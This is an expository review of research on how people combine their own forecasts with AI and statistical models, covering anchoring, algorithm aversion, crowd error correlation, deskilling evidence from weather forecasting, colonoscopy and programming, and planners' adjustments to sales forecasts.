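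Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies the odds by a factor that depends on how reliable the evidence is. If the AI's verdict should triple the odds, someone at 50% should rise to 75%, but someone at 5% should rise only to about 14%. In the experiment, people moved furthest when the AI contradicted a confident first answer, and less when they started near 50%. This may be reasonable, because a confident first answer may have been careless, and a contradiction is a good reason to look again. But a forecaster with strong grounds for saying 5% should be wary of a large jump just because a model disagrees.

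### When people hold back

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency. In experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), which Logg and colleagues summarise, people chose between relying on an algorithm's estimates and a human's, either their own or another participant's. Those who had seen the algorithm make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate on average, and they were more forgiving of human mistakes. People who hadn't seen it perform chose the algorithm more often than the human, so the aversion was a reaction to visible errors and not a general distrust of machines.

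This is a problem in forecasting, where even a perfect forecaster appears to be wrong much of the time. Events with a true probability of 80% fail to happen one time in five, and users who count those as errors will lose faith in a model they should give more weight. Abeliuk and colleagues likewise report that SAGE's users trusted the models less after seeing them do poorly, but the effect was small. A typical difference in a model's record changed the weight users gave it by about two percentage points.

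Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, note that feedback turned people away from algorithms in earlier studies where they predicted an outcome from a set of clues, but had the opposite effect in studies where they extended a data series. They suggest the reason may be that the studies with clues made people choose between two forecasts, while the others let people blend the advice with their own view. Logg and colleagues also found that appreciation of algorithms weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. An organisation that asks its staff to choose between the model's forecast and their own may therefore see more resistance than one that asks them for a revised forecast.

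Expertise had opposite effects in two studies. Logg and colleagues found that national security professionals, who make forecasts regularly, relied less on an algorithm's advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. In SAGE, the more skilled half of the forecasters gave the model a weight of about 0.15 when its forecast differed from theirs, and the less skilled half gave it 0.07. The skilled half also varied this weight more according to how helpful the model was likely to be on each question. Logg and colleagues identified experts by occupation, while in the SAGE study Abeliuk and colleagues ranked forecasters by their accuracy on 126 other questions. The results may differ because a forecasting job makes people confident in their own judgment, while skill at forecasting helps them recognise good advice.

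People's stated trust in models is a poor guide to what they do. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, found that a preference for one source didn't predict whether or how people used its advice. *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025) reports two experiments on geopolitical questions in which people tended to choose an adviser that combined human and algorithmic input, but revised their forecasts no differently than with the other advisers. The same gap appears with chatbots, at least outside forecasting. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants rated language models as more trustworthy and convincing than human advisers, yet they donated no differently to charity than people who had received no advice.

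### Looking for agreement

Some people use a model mainly to confirm their own forecasts. The Validators in Ming's pilot did this and had the worst scores of any group. SAGE's users showed a weaker form of the habit. When the model's forecast agreed with what they already believed, the less skilled half raised their weight on it from about 0.07 to 0.15, and the more skilled half from about 0.15 to 0.20. Abeliuk and colleagues conclude that this confirmation bias affected users more than anchoring on the model did.

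It reduced accuracy only slightly, however, and nearly all of the loss came from poor models. When a good model agrees with a person, both are probably close to the truth, so it hardly matters how much weight the person gives the model. A poor model can agree with a person who is wrong, which gives that person a reason to keep the wrong forecast.

Participants in the face experiment made the opposite mistake and ignored the AI's agreement. When the AI's verdict was "over 21", people who already put the probability of "over 21" above about 62% barely changed their estimates. When the verdict was "under 21", people below about 31% barely changed theirs. Agreement from an independent source is still evidence, so if the AI was better than chance, its "over 21" verdict should have made someone at 70% more confident. The AI gave no probability, so people who agreed with it had no obvious number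 to move toward.

### What shared advice does to a crowd

Advice that helps each person can hurt the average of their forecasts. Suppose 100 people make first estimates whose errors each have a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.1 between any two people's errors. The variance of their average is 0.1 + 0.9/100, or about 0.11. Now they all consult the same model, whose errors have a variance of 0.5 and no correlation with theirs, and each person gives it a weight of v. Each person's variance becomes

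(1 − v)² × 1 + v² × 0.5

and the variance of their average becomes

(1 − v)² × 0.109 + v² × 0.5

Averaging shrinks the people's own errors in the first term but not the model's error in the second, because everyone shares that error.

| Weight on the shared model | Each person's error variance | Error variance of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
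| 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A person who wants the most accurate forecast should give the model a weight of 0.67, which cuts the variance of their own forecast by two-thirds. If everyone does so, the variance of the crowd's average forecast doubles. The best weight for the crowd is only 0.18, because the average of 100 people was much more accurate than the model. If the model's variance were a tenth as large, at 0.05, the conflict would mostly disappear. Each person's best weight would then be 0.95, and if everyone used it, the variance of the average would fall from 0.11 to about 0.05.

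Spreading people across several models helps little if the models make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved Metaculus questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models. If the 100 people divided themselves evenly among three models with that correlation, the variance of the shared error would fall only from 0.50 to 0.42.

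The study compares its 0.77 with a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between people, taken from earlier research. The true gap is probably smaller, since yes-or-no questions tend to push everyone's errors in the same direction. *Wisdom from Diversity* provides a fairer comparison because it measured people and language models the same way. It used the Q-statistic, which is 0 when two answerers' mistakes are unrelated and approaches 1 when they make the same ones. The average was 0.86 among language models and 0.39 among people. Combining answers raised accuracy from 0.55 to 0.61 for people and from 0.61 to 0.65 for models.

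A wide range of forecasts doesn't guarantee independent errors. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) distinguishes the two and argues that averaging works only when errors are weakly correlated. Analysts who start from the same chatbot forecast of 70% and adjust it to anything between 60% and 80% will seem to disagree, but they will all be badly wrong if the chatbot was.

Direct evidence that AI advice harms the combined judgment of real crowds is mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* cites work by Fügener and colleagues in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but made the group's combined judgment worse. In Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment, the overconfident assistant worsened its group's median forecast only when the researchers excluded the Bitcoin question.

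*The Oracle's Fingerprint* also looked for an effect on Metaculus, using 179 questions that were open before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts did shift toward those the language models would have given, but mostly because both were moving toward the truth. With that taken into account, the remaining shift toward the models was small and not significant (p = 0.36), and the crowd's forecasts didn't become less varied.

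The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it can't rule one out. It is also weak because it compared forecasts from just before the launch with forecasts from about three months after it, when few people can have been consulting chatbots routinely, and because it measured the pull toward later models rather than the one people could have used at the time. Metaculus's crowd forecast is a median, so it would hardly move if only a minority copied a chatbot.

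### Forecasting first

The most common advice to hybrid teams is to have people commit to a forecast before they see the model's. This records each person's independent view, so a manager can calculate everyone's weight of advice and combine the first forecasts with the model's in a single step. In the example with 100 people, averaging the first forecasts and giving the model a weight of 0.18 produces a variance of 0.09, compared with 0.23 if each person blends in the model as suits them best. People could still revise their forecasts for their own use after seeing the model's.

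Forecasting before seeing the model's answer takes extra time, and a person's own number may become the anchor. Lippert's participants wrote down forecasts first and then moved only slightly toward a much better model. Liu and Sinchaisri's players also forecast first, and their average error fell from 69.4 to 45.6 in the first set of rounds, on a scale that ran to 1,000. Because everyone in these experiments forecast first, the results can't show whether doing so made people rely on the model less. No experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to forecast before or after seeing a language model's probability, so the case for forecasting first rests more on the arithmetic than on a direct test.

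### Giving reasons without a number

A model could also give its reasons and let the person choose the probability, so that people have no number to anchor on. Ming's "Socratic" model, which withheld answers, came closest to this. The would-be Automators did no better with it than people without AI, so the number was the part of the model's help that was useful to them.

*From Text to Trust* tested adding a language model's analyses to another AI model's advice. The analyses didn't significantly change people's accuracy or their reliance on the AI, whether people saw them all at once or one at a time. Hiding the model's forecast makes most sense when an organisation wants independent human judgments to combine later and is willing to accept worse individual forecasts.

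### Showing the track record

People can't choose a sensible weight for a model's advice without knowing how good the model is. Kovach and colleagues told about half of their participants how accurate the AI was and how often it gave each verdict for people over and under 21. These figures didn't lead participants to weigh the AI's verdicts as a careful statistician would. Both groups hardly changed their estimates when the AI agreed with them and changed them most when it contradicted them.

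People may also give a model less credit than a person for a good but imperfect record. In an experiment on business decisions, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, found that a high but imperfect accuracy rate increased reliance on human advisers more than on algorithms, especially in decisions that people expected to have to justify to someone else.

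An overall record also doesn't show which questions the model is good at. Abeliuk and colleagues suggest telling forecasters how well the model is likely to do on each question, based on the question's type and data source. In their simulations, people forecast better if they were better at spotting when the model would help. But a record takes months to build, and by then the organisation may be using a different model. Showing the model's misses can also cause algorithm aversion. A fairer display would put the user's own Brier score beside the model's for the same questions, since the difference between those scores determines the best weight to give the model.

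### Making advice harder to get, or bending it

In the 2025 experiments on geopolitical questions, people who had to pay for advice asked for it more judiciously and gained more accuracy when they did. The group may not have gained more in total, because people who don't ask gain nothing. Even a small obstacle can stop some people from using the model. Liu and Sinchaisri made players type a code to see the personal AI's number. Players obtained the advice in 51% of rounds when the code had four characters and in 25% when it had ten. Twenty of the 69 players never obtained it.

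Liu and Sinchaisri also tested whether one adviser could offset another's mistakes. If the personal AI's number was 50 too high, the city's system gave one that was 50 too low. The average error was 24.9 with the offset and 30.3 without it, but with only 69 players the difference could be chance. The researchers could calculate the offset only because they already knew the right answers. People would also lose trust in an adviser if they found out that its numbers were deliberately distorted.

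### When copying is the right choice

Most of these remedies aim to make people rely on the model less, which is a mistake if the model is much better than they are. When the model's Brier score is lower than the person's by at least D, the person should adopt the model's forecast.

People who anchor strongly on a better model will usually improve. Ming's Automators did better than people without a model by doing roughly this, although they did worse than the models alone. Procedures that protect people's independence from such a model will make their own forecasts worse.

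## Do forecasters lose skill when the model does the work?

Forecasters who copy a better model make better forecasts, but they may lose some of their own skill. Whether this happens is unknown, because no published study seems to have measured forecasters' accuracy without AI both before and after they worked with it for months or years. The closest is *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025), which reports that financial analysts' forecasts became less accurate after they adopted generative AI. But the analysts were still using AI for the later forecasts, and the paper examines conflicting signals and limited attention as possible causes, not lost ability.

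Deskilling means that people lose an ability because a machine now does the task for them. Experienced forecasters could get worse at forecasting without the model or at noticing when its forecast is bad, and newcomers could fail to learn either skill. Which loss matters depends on how the team uses the model. Averaging human and AI forecasts works only if people can forecast independently, while people who decide when to override the model must be able to spot its errors.

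### Late feedback and noisy scores

People become better forecasters by making forecasts and seeing how they turn out. Berger and colleagues cite research in which seeing the right answer after each case helped people judge their own accuracy and that of their advisers. Weather forecasters get this feedback the next day, while political forecasters may wait months for one noisy outcome.

The same noise makes a loss of skill hard to detect. Suppose a forecaster always says 80% on questions whose true probability is 80%. She scores 0.04 when the event happens and 0.64 when it doesn't, so her average Brier score is 0.16 and the standard deviation of a single score is 0.24. If her average worsened by 0.02, she would need about 2,300 resolved questions from before the change and 2,300 from after it for an 80% chance of detecting the loss at the 5% significance level. At ten questions a week, each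 set would take more than four years to collect. Twenty forecasters answering different questions at that rate could collect each set in under three months, so a large organisation could run the missing study.

Scores that people earn with a model's help can't replace a test of how well they work alone. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles in three phases and could ask an AI for help only in the second. In the third phase, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. The people who asked may already have been weaker solvers. But their scores with the AI overstated how well they later did alone, so a manager who sees only a team's assisted scores could miss a decline in its members' own ability.

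### Weather forecasters and computer guidance

Weather forecasters have used computer forecasts since the late 1950s. By the 1970s, the US weather service was also sending its local offices Model Output Statistics (MOS), a method that turns the output of weather models into local forecasts such as the chance of rain. Snellman (1977), who ran scientific services for the weather service's western region, warned in *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* that forecasters were giving up their own judgment, a trend he called "meteorological cancer". He wrote that a forecaster could come to work, put the computer's guidance into words and go home without once using his own knowledge. Forecasters had an incentive to do this, because managers usually criticised those who departed from the guidance and were wrong, but seldom praised those who departed from it and were right.

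Snellman's evidence for a loss of skill was thin. The Chicago office's forecasts had become slightly worse over six years and then improved for two, and he said he needed more information to be confident of the cause. Cooley, Zbar and colleagues later found, in *National Weather Service Public Forecast Verification Summary*, that local forecasters still beat the guidance between 1973 and 1978, but by a generally shrinking margin. By 2003 the margin had gone, according to *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts Versus Model Output Statistics*, by Baars, Mass and Albright, which compared official forecasts for 30 US cities with a plain average of four MOS forecasts. The average had a Brier score of 0.090 for rain, against 0.094 for the human forecasters, and was also slightly better on temperature.

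Better guidance would also shrink the margin, so the shrinkage doesn't show that forecasters lost skill. Cooley and colleagues found that both the human forecasts and the guidance gradually improved over those five years. Forecasters never worked without the computer in these comparisons, so half a century of scoring can't show how well they would have done alone.

The records are more informative about whether forecasters can spot bad guidance. In *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, Novak, Bailey and colleagues studied national forecasters' changes to MOS temperatures in 2012. Small changes reduced the error by about 5%. Changes of at least 8°F were rare, but they usually went in the right direction and reduced the error by about 15%. The forecasters' advantage over the leading European model in next-day forecasts of heavy rain had also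 nearly doubled in five years. People who had used computer guidance throughout their careers were therefore still learning when to overrule it.

However, the forecasters may have caught the errors by looking at other models. They failed to beat the best automated blend of several models with known biases removed. In the 2003 data, Baars and colleagues found that on days when the temperature changed by at least 10°F, human forecasters had an average error of 3.64°F, compared with 3.48°F for the averaged guidance. That gap was wider than on ordinary days, although one would expect human judgment to help most when temperatures change suddenly.

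A good overall score can also hide a useful human skill. In 1976, Snellman compared forecasts of cloud height at 16 airports. Forecasters correctly predicted 28% of the cases of low cloud and MOS only 11%, but the two scored about the same under the weather service's standard method.

AI models have since increased the guidance's lead over official forecasts. In 2025, Google DeepMind's hurricane model "slightly outperformed" the US National Hurricane Center's own forecasts of Atlantic storm tracks 12 to 72 hours ahead, according to The Weather Network's *This AI weather model helped predict 2025's huge hurricanes*. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that the model also beat the official track forecasts in 2026, up to September 6. Forecasters tested the new AI systems and began using them as guidance during the 2025 season (National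 Weather Service, 2026), so their forecasts were on average less accurate than those of a model they could consult. After one or two seasons, this is more likely due to the model's rapid improvement and the weight forecasters gave it than to a loss of skill.

Weather forecasters are well placed to keep their skills because they get prompt, frequent feedback and their forecasts are scored. Even if they have kept their ability to spot errors, that is weak evidence that people who forecast elections or wars would keep theirs.

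### Doctors working without the AI

The best evidence on unaided ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. AI systems now mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. According to Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, they compared 795 examinations from the three months before the system arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% interval for the change: −10.5 to −1.6 points). The 19 doctors averaged 28 years of experience.

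The study wasn't randomised, and the patients differed between the two periods. The later group had more men, who were more likely to have adenomas, and this difference makes the result stronger. After the researchers adjusted for this and other factors, the odds of detection were still 31% lower. But they didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which affects how much doctors find.

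*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that other measures didn't fall significantly, and argues that this is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is only partly convincing. The average number of adenomas found per examination fell by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, which is about the same proportion as the fall in the detection rate and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.071). But the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, didn't change.

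A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so their rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish rates.

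| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, experienced | 28.4% | | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish doctors in the right-hand column were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors no longer had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may be a temporary effect that fades once doctors stop using AI. Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegian doctors did not lose skill because the AI hadn't improved their results and they may have paid it little attention. A modest loss is also possible, since the 95% interval for the experienced doctors is consistent with a final rate anywhere from about 23% to 31%.

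*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study, so the case for a loss of unaided skill rests on one contested result. That result applies only loosely to forecasting, since finding a growth on a screen is a visual task. But people in both jobs can lose skill without noticing, because a doctor usually doesn't find out about a missed adenoma and a forecaster gets no clear signal that their judgment has slipped. A mixed schedule is also common in offices, where people use a model for some questions and not for others.

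### Newcomers who learn with a model

Newcomers may never acquire a skill if a model does the work while they are supposed to be learning it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers who had never used a particular Python library. All of them had 35 minutes to complete two tasks with the library, and a randomly chosen half had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

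The group with AI did worse on the quiz (p = 0.010) and wasn't significantly faster at the tasks. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without, although the paper's difference of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz is about 15 percentage points. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which probably taught them to find errors.

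How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns:

| How the programmer used the AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
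| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check and fix the code | 4 | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and people sorted themselves into them, so the more curious or capable programmers may have asked better questions. Random assignment supports only the overall difference between having the AI and not having it. The quiz came straight after the tasks and covered two short exercises, so it measured initial learning, not what people remember after a year on the job.

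The likely equivalent in forecasting is a junior analyst who asks a model for a probability and never has to find a base rate or weigh conflicting reports. That analyst may struggle to notice when the model has chosen the wrong base rate, much as the programmers who used AI were worst at finding errors.

Some evidence from trainee endoscopists points the other way. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with AI detection later did better in their own colonoscopies than those who trained without it, but the study looked back at the records of only six doctors. In the Norwegian trial, inexperienced doctors found more while the AI was on, but they kept none of the gain once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The AI in these studies pointed out things for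 the doctor to examine, whereas the coding assistant could do the whole task. A model that shows a trainee forecaster a relevant past case may therefore teach more than one that gives a finished probability.

### What people learn from working with an AI

The Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences has now published the reanalysis by Berger and colleagues, which linked better team results to feedback on the right answers. In October 2026, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development announced the work and said that research had underestimated human–AI teams (idw, *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*, 2026).

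Most of the experiments with feedback reported only average performance over the whole session, which would hide any improvement during it. In three studies, the researchers could follow people from trial to trial. Participants in these studies learned to side with the AI when it performed better, but only if they had informative signals to learn from. These results suggest that people can learn when to trust an AI. They don't show that people keep or improve their own skill, because the studies measured the team's performance. Someone could learn when to rely on a good model and still become worse at forecasting alone. It is also unclear from the announcement how far the findings apply to language models.

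Some people get better at working without AI. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports on people who rated the accuracy of AI-written material. The accuracy of unassisted raters rose from 75.1% in the first wave of the study to 82.7% in the third. By then, the form of AI help that had worked best no longer improved accuracy significantly, and showing raters the model's own verdicts and confidence made them less accurate.

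By contrast, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) followed people for four weeks as they judged whether news items were true. This task is closer to forecasting than colonoscopy is, since it involves weighing written evidence under uncertainty. People were more accurate while talking with an AI, but when they then judged new items alone, their accuracy declined from week to week (p < 0.001). They took each solo test right after receiving AI help, so the decline may partly reflect a temporary drop and not a lasting loss of skill.

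### Unaided practice and its cost

The obvious countermeasure is to have people forecast regularly without the model and to score their forecasts. Snellman compared a forecaster who steps in only in a crisis to an athlete who must play in big games without ever practising.

Forecasting has an advantage over medicine here because a team can answer the same question twice. If people forecast before seeing the model's answer, the team can still publish the model's forecast or a combination, so the practice takes time but doesn't reduce accuracy. If the team instead publishes the unaided forecasts, its average Brier score worsens by the share of questions used for practice times the gap between the human and model scores. With a human score of 0.15, a model score of 0.11 and a tenth of the questions used for practice, the average worsens from 0.110 to 0.114.

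The time that unaided practice takes may be a bigger drawback. De Neufville estimates that an AI system can do a week of his research in half an hour, which implies that a thorough unaided forecast takes a lot of time. Teams could reduce this by choosing small questions that resolve within days, which would also bring feedback sooner. But forecasters would then get little practice at the slow political questions where feedback is scarcest.

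Working without AI some of the time may not be enough to preserve skill if the work isn't scored. The Polish doctors kept doing some colonoscopies without AI, and if the decline in their detection rate was real, that practice didn't prevent it. The more encouraging examples all involved scoring. In December 1975, Snellman's region began using the Brier score to compare each office's rain forecasts with MOS, and sent every office a weekly ranking. That winter, the forecasters' lead over MOS grew after several years of shrinking, and their rain forecasts were the best the region had ever issued. Purcell describes a similar case in Winnipeg, where the Canadian weather service began scoring its public forecasts in detail in 2001 and saw considerable improvement. Novak and colleagues also recommend prompt scoring, and advise forecasters to start from the best available guidance and change it only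 when they are confident.

These accounts come from people involved in the programmes and have no comparison group, and Snellman had only one winter of results. The forecasters could also see the model's guidance, so the scoring trained them to improve on a model, not to forecast without one. An organisation that wants independent forecasts to average with the model's would have to hide the model's forecasts during practice, while one that wants people to catch bad forecasts should show them the model's forecasts and score their changes.

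Snellman scored forecasters relative to MOS partly so that offices in wet and dry places could compete fairly. The same method removes much of the luck from any forecaster's record. In the earlier example, scoring the forecaster against a reference forecast 14 points from her own would cut the number of questions needed to detect a loss of 0.02 from 2,300 to about 500 in each period. The reference has to stay the same, because a forecaster whose skill hadn't changed would seem to decline against a model that kept improving. An open-weight model would work, because an organisation can store it and run it unchanged.

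The programming experiment suggests letting newcomers ask the model about concepts and evidence but not for its forecast, at least until they have made their own. Ming's question-asking model worked this way, though participants disliked it. The newcomers' early forecasts will probably be worse than the model's, but the team doesn't have to use them. Whether the training is worthwhile depends on how much longer people can improve on the model's forecasts.

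## Which parts of a forecasting question suit people, and which suit the model?

People can improve on a strong model's forecast only at the steps where they know or notice something that the model doesn't take into account. A forecaster has to choose and word the question, find out how often similar things have happened, gather news, judge how this case differs, set a probability, update it, and explain it to whoever will act on it. Companies that forecast sales have produced good field data on some of these steps. The evidence on forecasting world events is thinner, and for several steps it consists only of the opinions of people who sell forecasts or write about them.

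### Choosing and wording the question

Models can now word questions about as well as the staff of a forecasting platform. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) tested a system built by their own company, FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts. AI agents used news articles, company analyses and web searches to write 14,073 questions. Other agents removed duplicates and any questions that were ambiguous, too easy or hard to resolve, which left 1,499. An expert checked 100 of those and annulled three, which implies an annulment rate of about 4%, compared with roughly 8% in Metaculus's history. With so few questions checked, the true rate could be as high as 8.4%, so the system may be no better than Metaculus's writers.

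The agents were not as good at finding questions worth asking. Outside forecasters accepted about three-quarters of a sample of 149 questions, but called 17% trivial or uninteresting and 8% flawed. Web search also helped a great deal. In earlier trials without it, models proposed questions whose answers were already known, such as whether a space mission would fly in 2025 after its operators had moved it to 2026.

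Only the person who needs the forecast knows what decision it is for. Good Judgment collects its topics from decision makers and warns that questions chosen any other way may become a "parlor game". The company has a commercial interest in this view, but a bakery business provides a real example of the risk. *Exploring the Synergies in Human-AI Hybrids* (Fahse and Schmitt, 2023) covers 1.4 million of the bakery's sales forecasts over 69 months. The business used an AI system to reduce forecast error and therefore overproduction. Errors fell, but over time so did the forecasts and sales.

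A person may also need to clarify a question's wording. On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Alexander asked how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. Two AI forecasters gave 7% and 8.8%. A human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how she read an ambiguity in the question. Someone has to decide, for instance, whether "half" refers to the number of colds or the number of people who catch one, because research can't settle that.

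### Base rates and news

People neglect base rates even when they are given them. *Information use in supply chain forecasting* reports two experiments in which forecasters received the average sales increase from past promotions, a statistical forecast, and details about the coming promotion. The details distracted them from the average, and they misinterpreted the information they were given.

de Neufville considers this AI's main advantage. In his view, people often use judgment because a proper analysis would take too long, whereas a model can base almost every part of a forecast on explicit historical rates. He works with an AI forecasting company, so he isn't a neutral observer. The ForecastBench results do fit his view, since AI systems caught up with superforecasters first on the questions that software generates from data series.

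Someone still has to decide which past cases count as similar. In Human Forest, a method that predates language models, people made that choice and a database did the counting. No study seems to have compared people with current models on this step. Models do gain from breaking a question into parts. When Bosse and colleagues had their system work through sub-questions first, its Brier score on a subset of the questions improved from 0.141 to 0.132.

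People can't match AI forecasters on speed or cost when gathering published news. FutureSearch's forecaster took five minutes and $8 to answer the question about colds, and cited 212 sources. According to de Neufville, Preseen's forecaster read election results in Amharic from the PDFs of Ethiopia's election board. He adds that AI forecasters can't always read web pages that people can. When Bosse and colleagues used AI agents to determine how their questions had turned out, those running on Gemini 3 Pro also tended to accept snippets from search results without checking the source. A person resolving questions carefully needed 13 minutes for each, or about 325 hours for the full set.

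A model can't find unpublished information by searching. What a supplier says on the phone, a remark at a closed meeting or the view from an office window enters the forecast only if a person adds it.

### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example of such knowledge in the 1950s. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, because the injury is decisive and too rare for the formula to include. Forecasting researchers now call any such fact a broken-leg cue.

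The example is convincing because the leg is certainly broken. In practice, the person has a rumour or an impression. Suppose that a model puts an event at 90%, and a colleague hears something that would cut the chance to 2% if it were true. If she is right with probability q, and 90% is the correct figure when she is wrong, the event's real chance is

0.90 − 0.88q

If a model forecasts 90% and a person sees an exception that would make the probability 2%, the best forecast is an average of the two, with 2% weighted by the probability q that the person is right. Any other forecast worsens the expected Brier score by the square of its distance from that average. Keeping 90% adds (0.88q)² to the score and switching to 2% adds (0.88(1 − q))², so switching is better only if q is above one half. When q is 0.7, the best forecast is 28%, keeping 90% adds 0.38, and switching to 2% adds 0.07. People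 who overrule a model completely therefore have to be right about their exceptions more than half the time to improve on its forecasts, and they do better still if they allow for being wrong.

### What happens when planners adjust sales forecasts

At companies that forecast demand, software produces a forecast for each product, and planners change some of them because they know about a promotion, a lost customer or a shortage. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. The planners' adjustments improved accuracy on average at three of the four. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while smaller ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, and more often went in the wrong direction.

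In the working paper behind that article, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006) split the adjustments at each company into a smaller and a larger half, assuming that planners make large changes when they trust their information. The table shows how often planners were right about whether sales would be above or below the software's forecast, and the median error before and after their adjustments.

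| Adjustment | Right direction, smaller half | Right direction, larger half | Median error before | Median error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three manufacturers, upward | 55% | 74% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Three manufacturers, downward | 63% | 79% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| One retailer, upward | 36% | 61% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| One retailer, downward | 77% | 82% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

The retailer's planners did worse than a coin toss when they made small upward adjustments, and their upward adjustments overall doubled the median error. The manufacturers' upward adjustments improved the median but raised the average error from 29% to 40%, because some were much too large. Fildes and colleagues attribute the pattern to optimism. The forecasting meetings usually included marketing and sales staff, whose plans depended on the product selling. Analysts who forecast wars or elections rarely work with sales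 staff, but they can also want a particular outcome.

Large adjustments that people made for a specific reason did best, and these most resemble broken-leg cases. In 2012, US weather forecasters' rare large changes to computer guidance also reduced the error more than their small changes did. However, the planners were correcting weak software. At the retailer, repeating the previous week's sales gave a lower median error than either the software or the adjusted forecast in every product group. Experts' adjustments may add nothing when the statistical forecast is already good.

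A later analysis is less encouraging. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) analyzed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies in one framework and found that planners' adjustments typically helped for only just over half of the products. Planners sometimes have relevant information that the algorithm lacks, but the researchers found little evidence that they made good use of it. Planners seemed instead to respond to cues of little or no value.

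### New products and established ones

*Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that varied the amount of human input. A consumer goods company used a machine learning system, not a language model, to forecast sales of 1,888 products to a large Chinese online retailer in six steps. The researchers randomly assigned each product to one of three arrangements: the system worked alone, the company's 15 expert forecasters could intervene at the two main steps, or they could intervene at all six. The researchers classed a product as uncertain if it had been on sale for less than six months. The table gives average errors as a proportion of actual sales.

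| Product and horizon | System alone | People at two steps | People at all six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, 2 weeks ahead | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.99 |
| New, 13 weeks ahead | 1.05 | 0.92 | 2.23 |
| Established, 2 weeks ahead | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Established, 13 weeks ahead | 1.59 | 1.35 | 0.78 |

The system alone did best for new products over two weeks, although its lead over light human input was not significant. Human input at every step halved the error for established products over 13 weeks but more than doubled it for new products at both horizons.

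People's knowledge counted for less with new products, even though these have little sales history. The researchers suggest that people read patterns into short, noisy sales records, while the system can borrow information from other products. Over longer periods and with more history, experts can recognise a product's life cycle or an odd break in its sales.

The experiment's results come only from forecasts made in the last week of a 50-week run, in April 2020, when the pandemic was disrupting retail. The paper's description of the 13-week measure is also unclear. The measure could be the ratio of forecast to actual sales, which would make 1.00 a perfect score, but even then full human input would be best for established products and worst for new ones.

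A related framework in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Pair People and AI for Better Product Demand Forecasting* also gives people the smallest role when demand is volatile and products are short-lived. It gives them the largest role when demand is volatile and products are long-lived. Revilla and colleagues' test can't confirm that, because it classified products by age, not by how much their sales varied.

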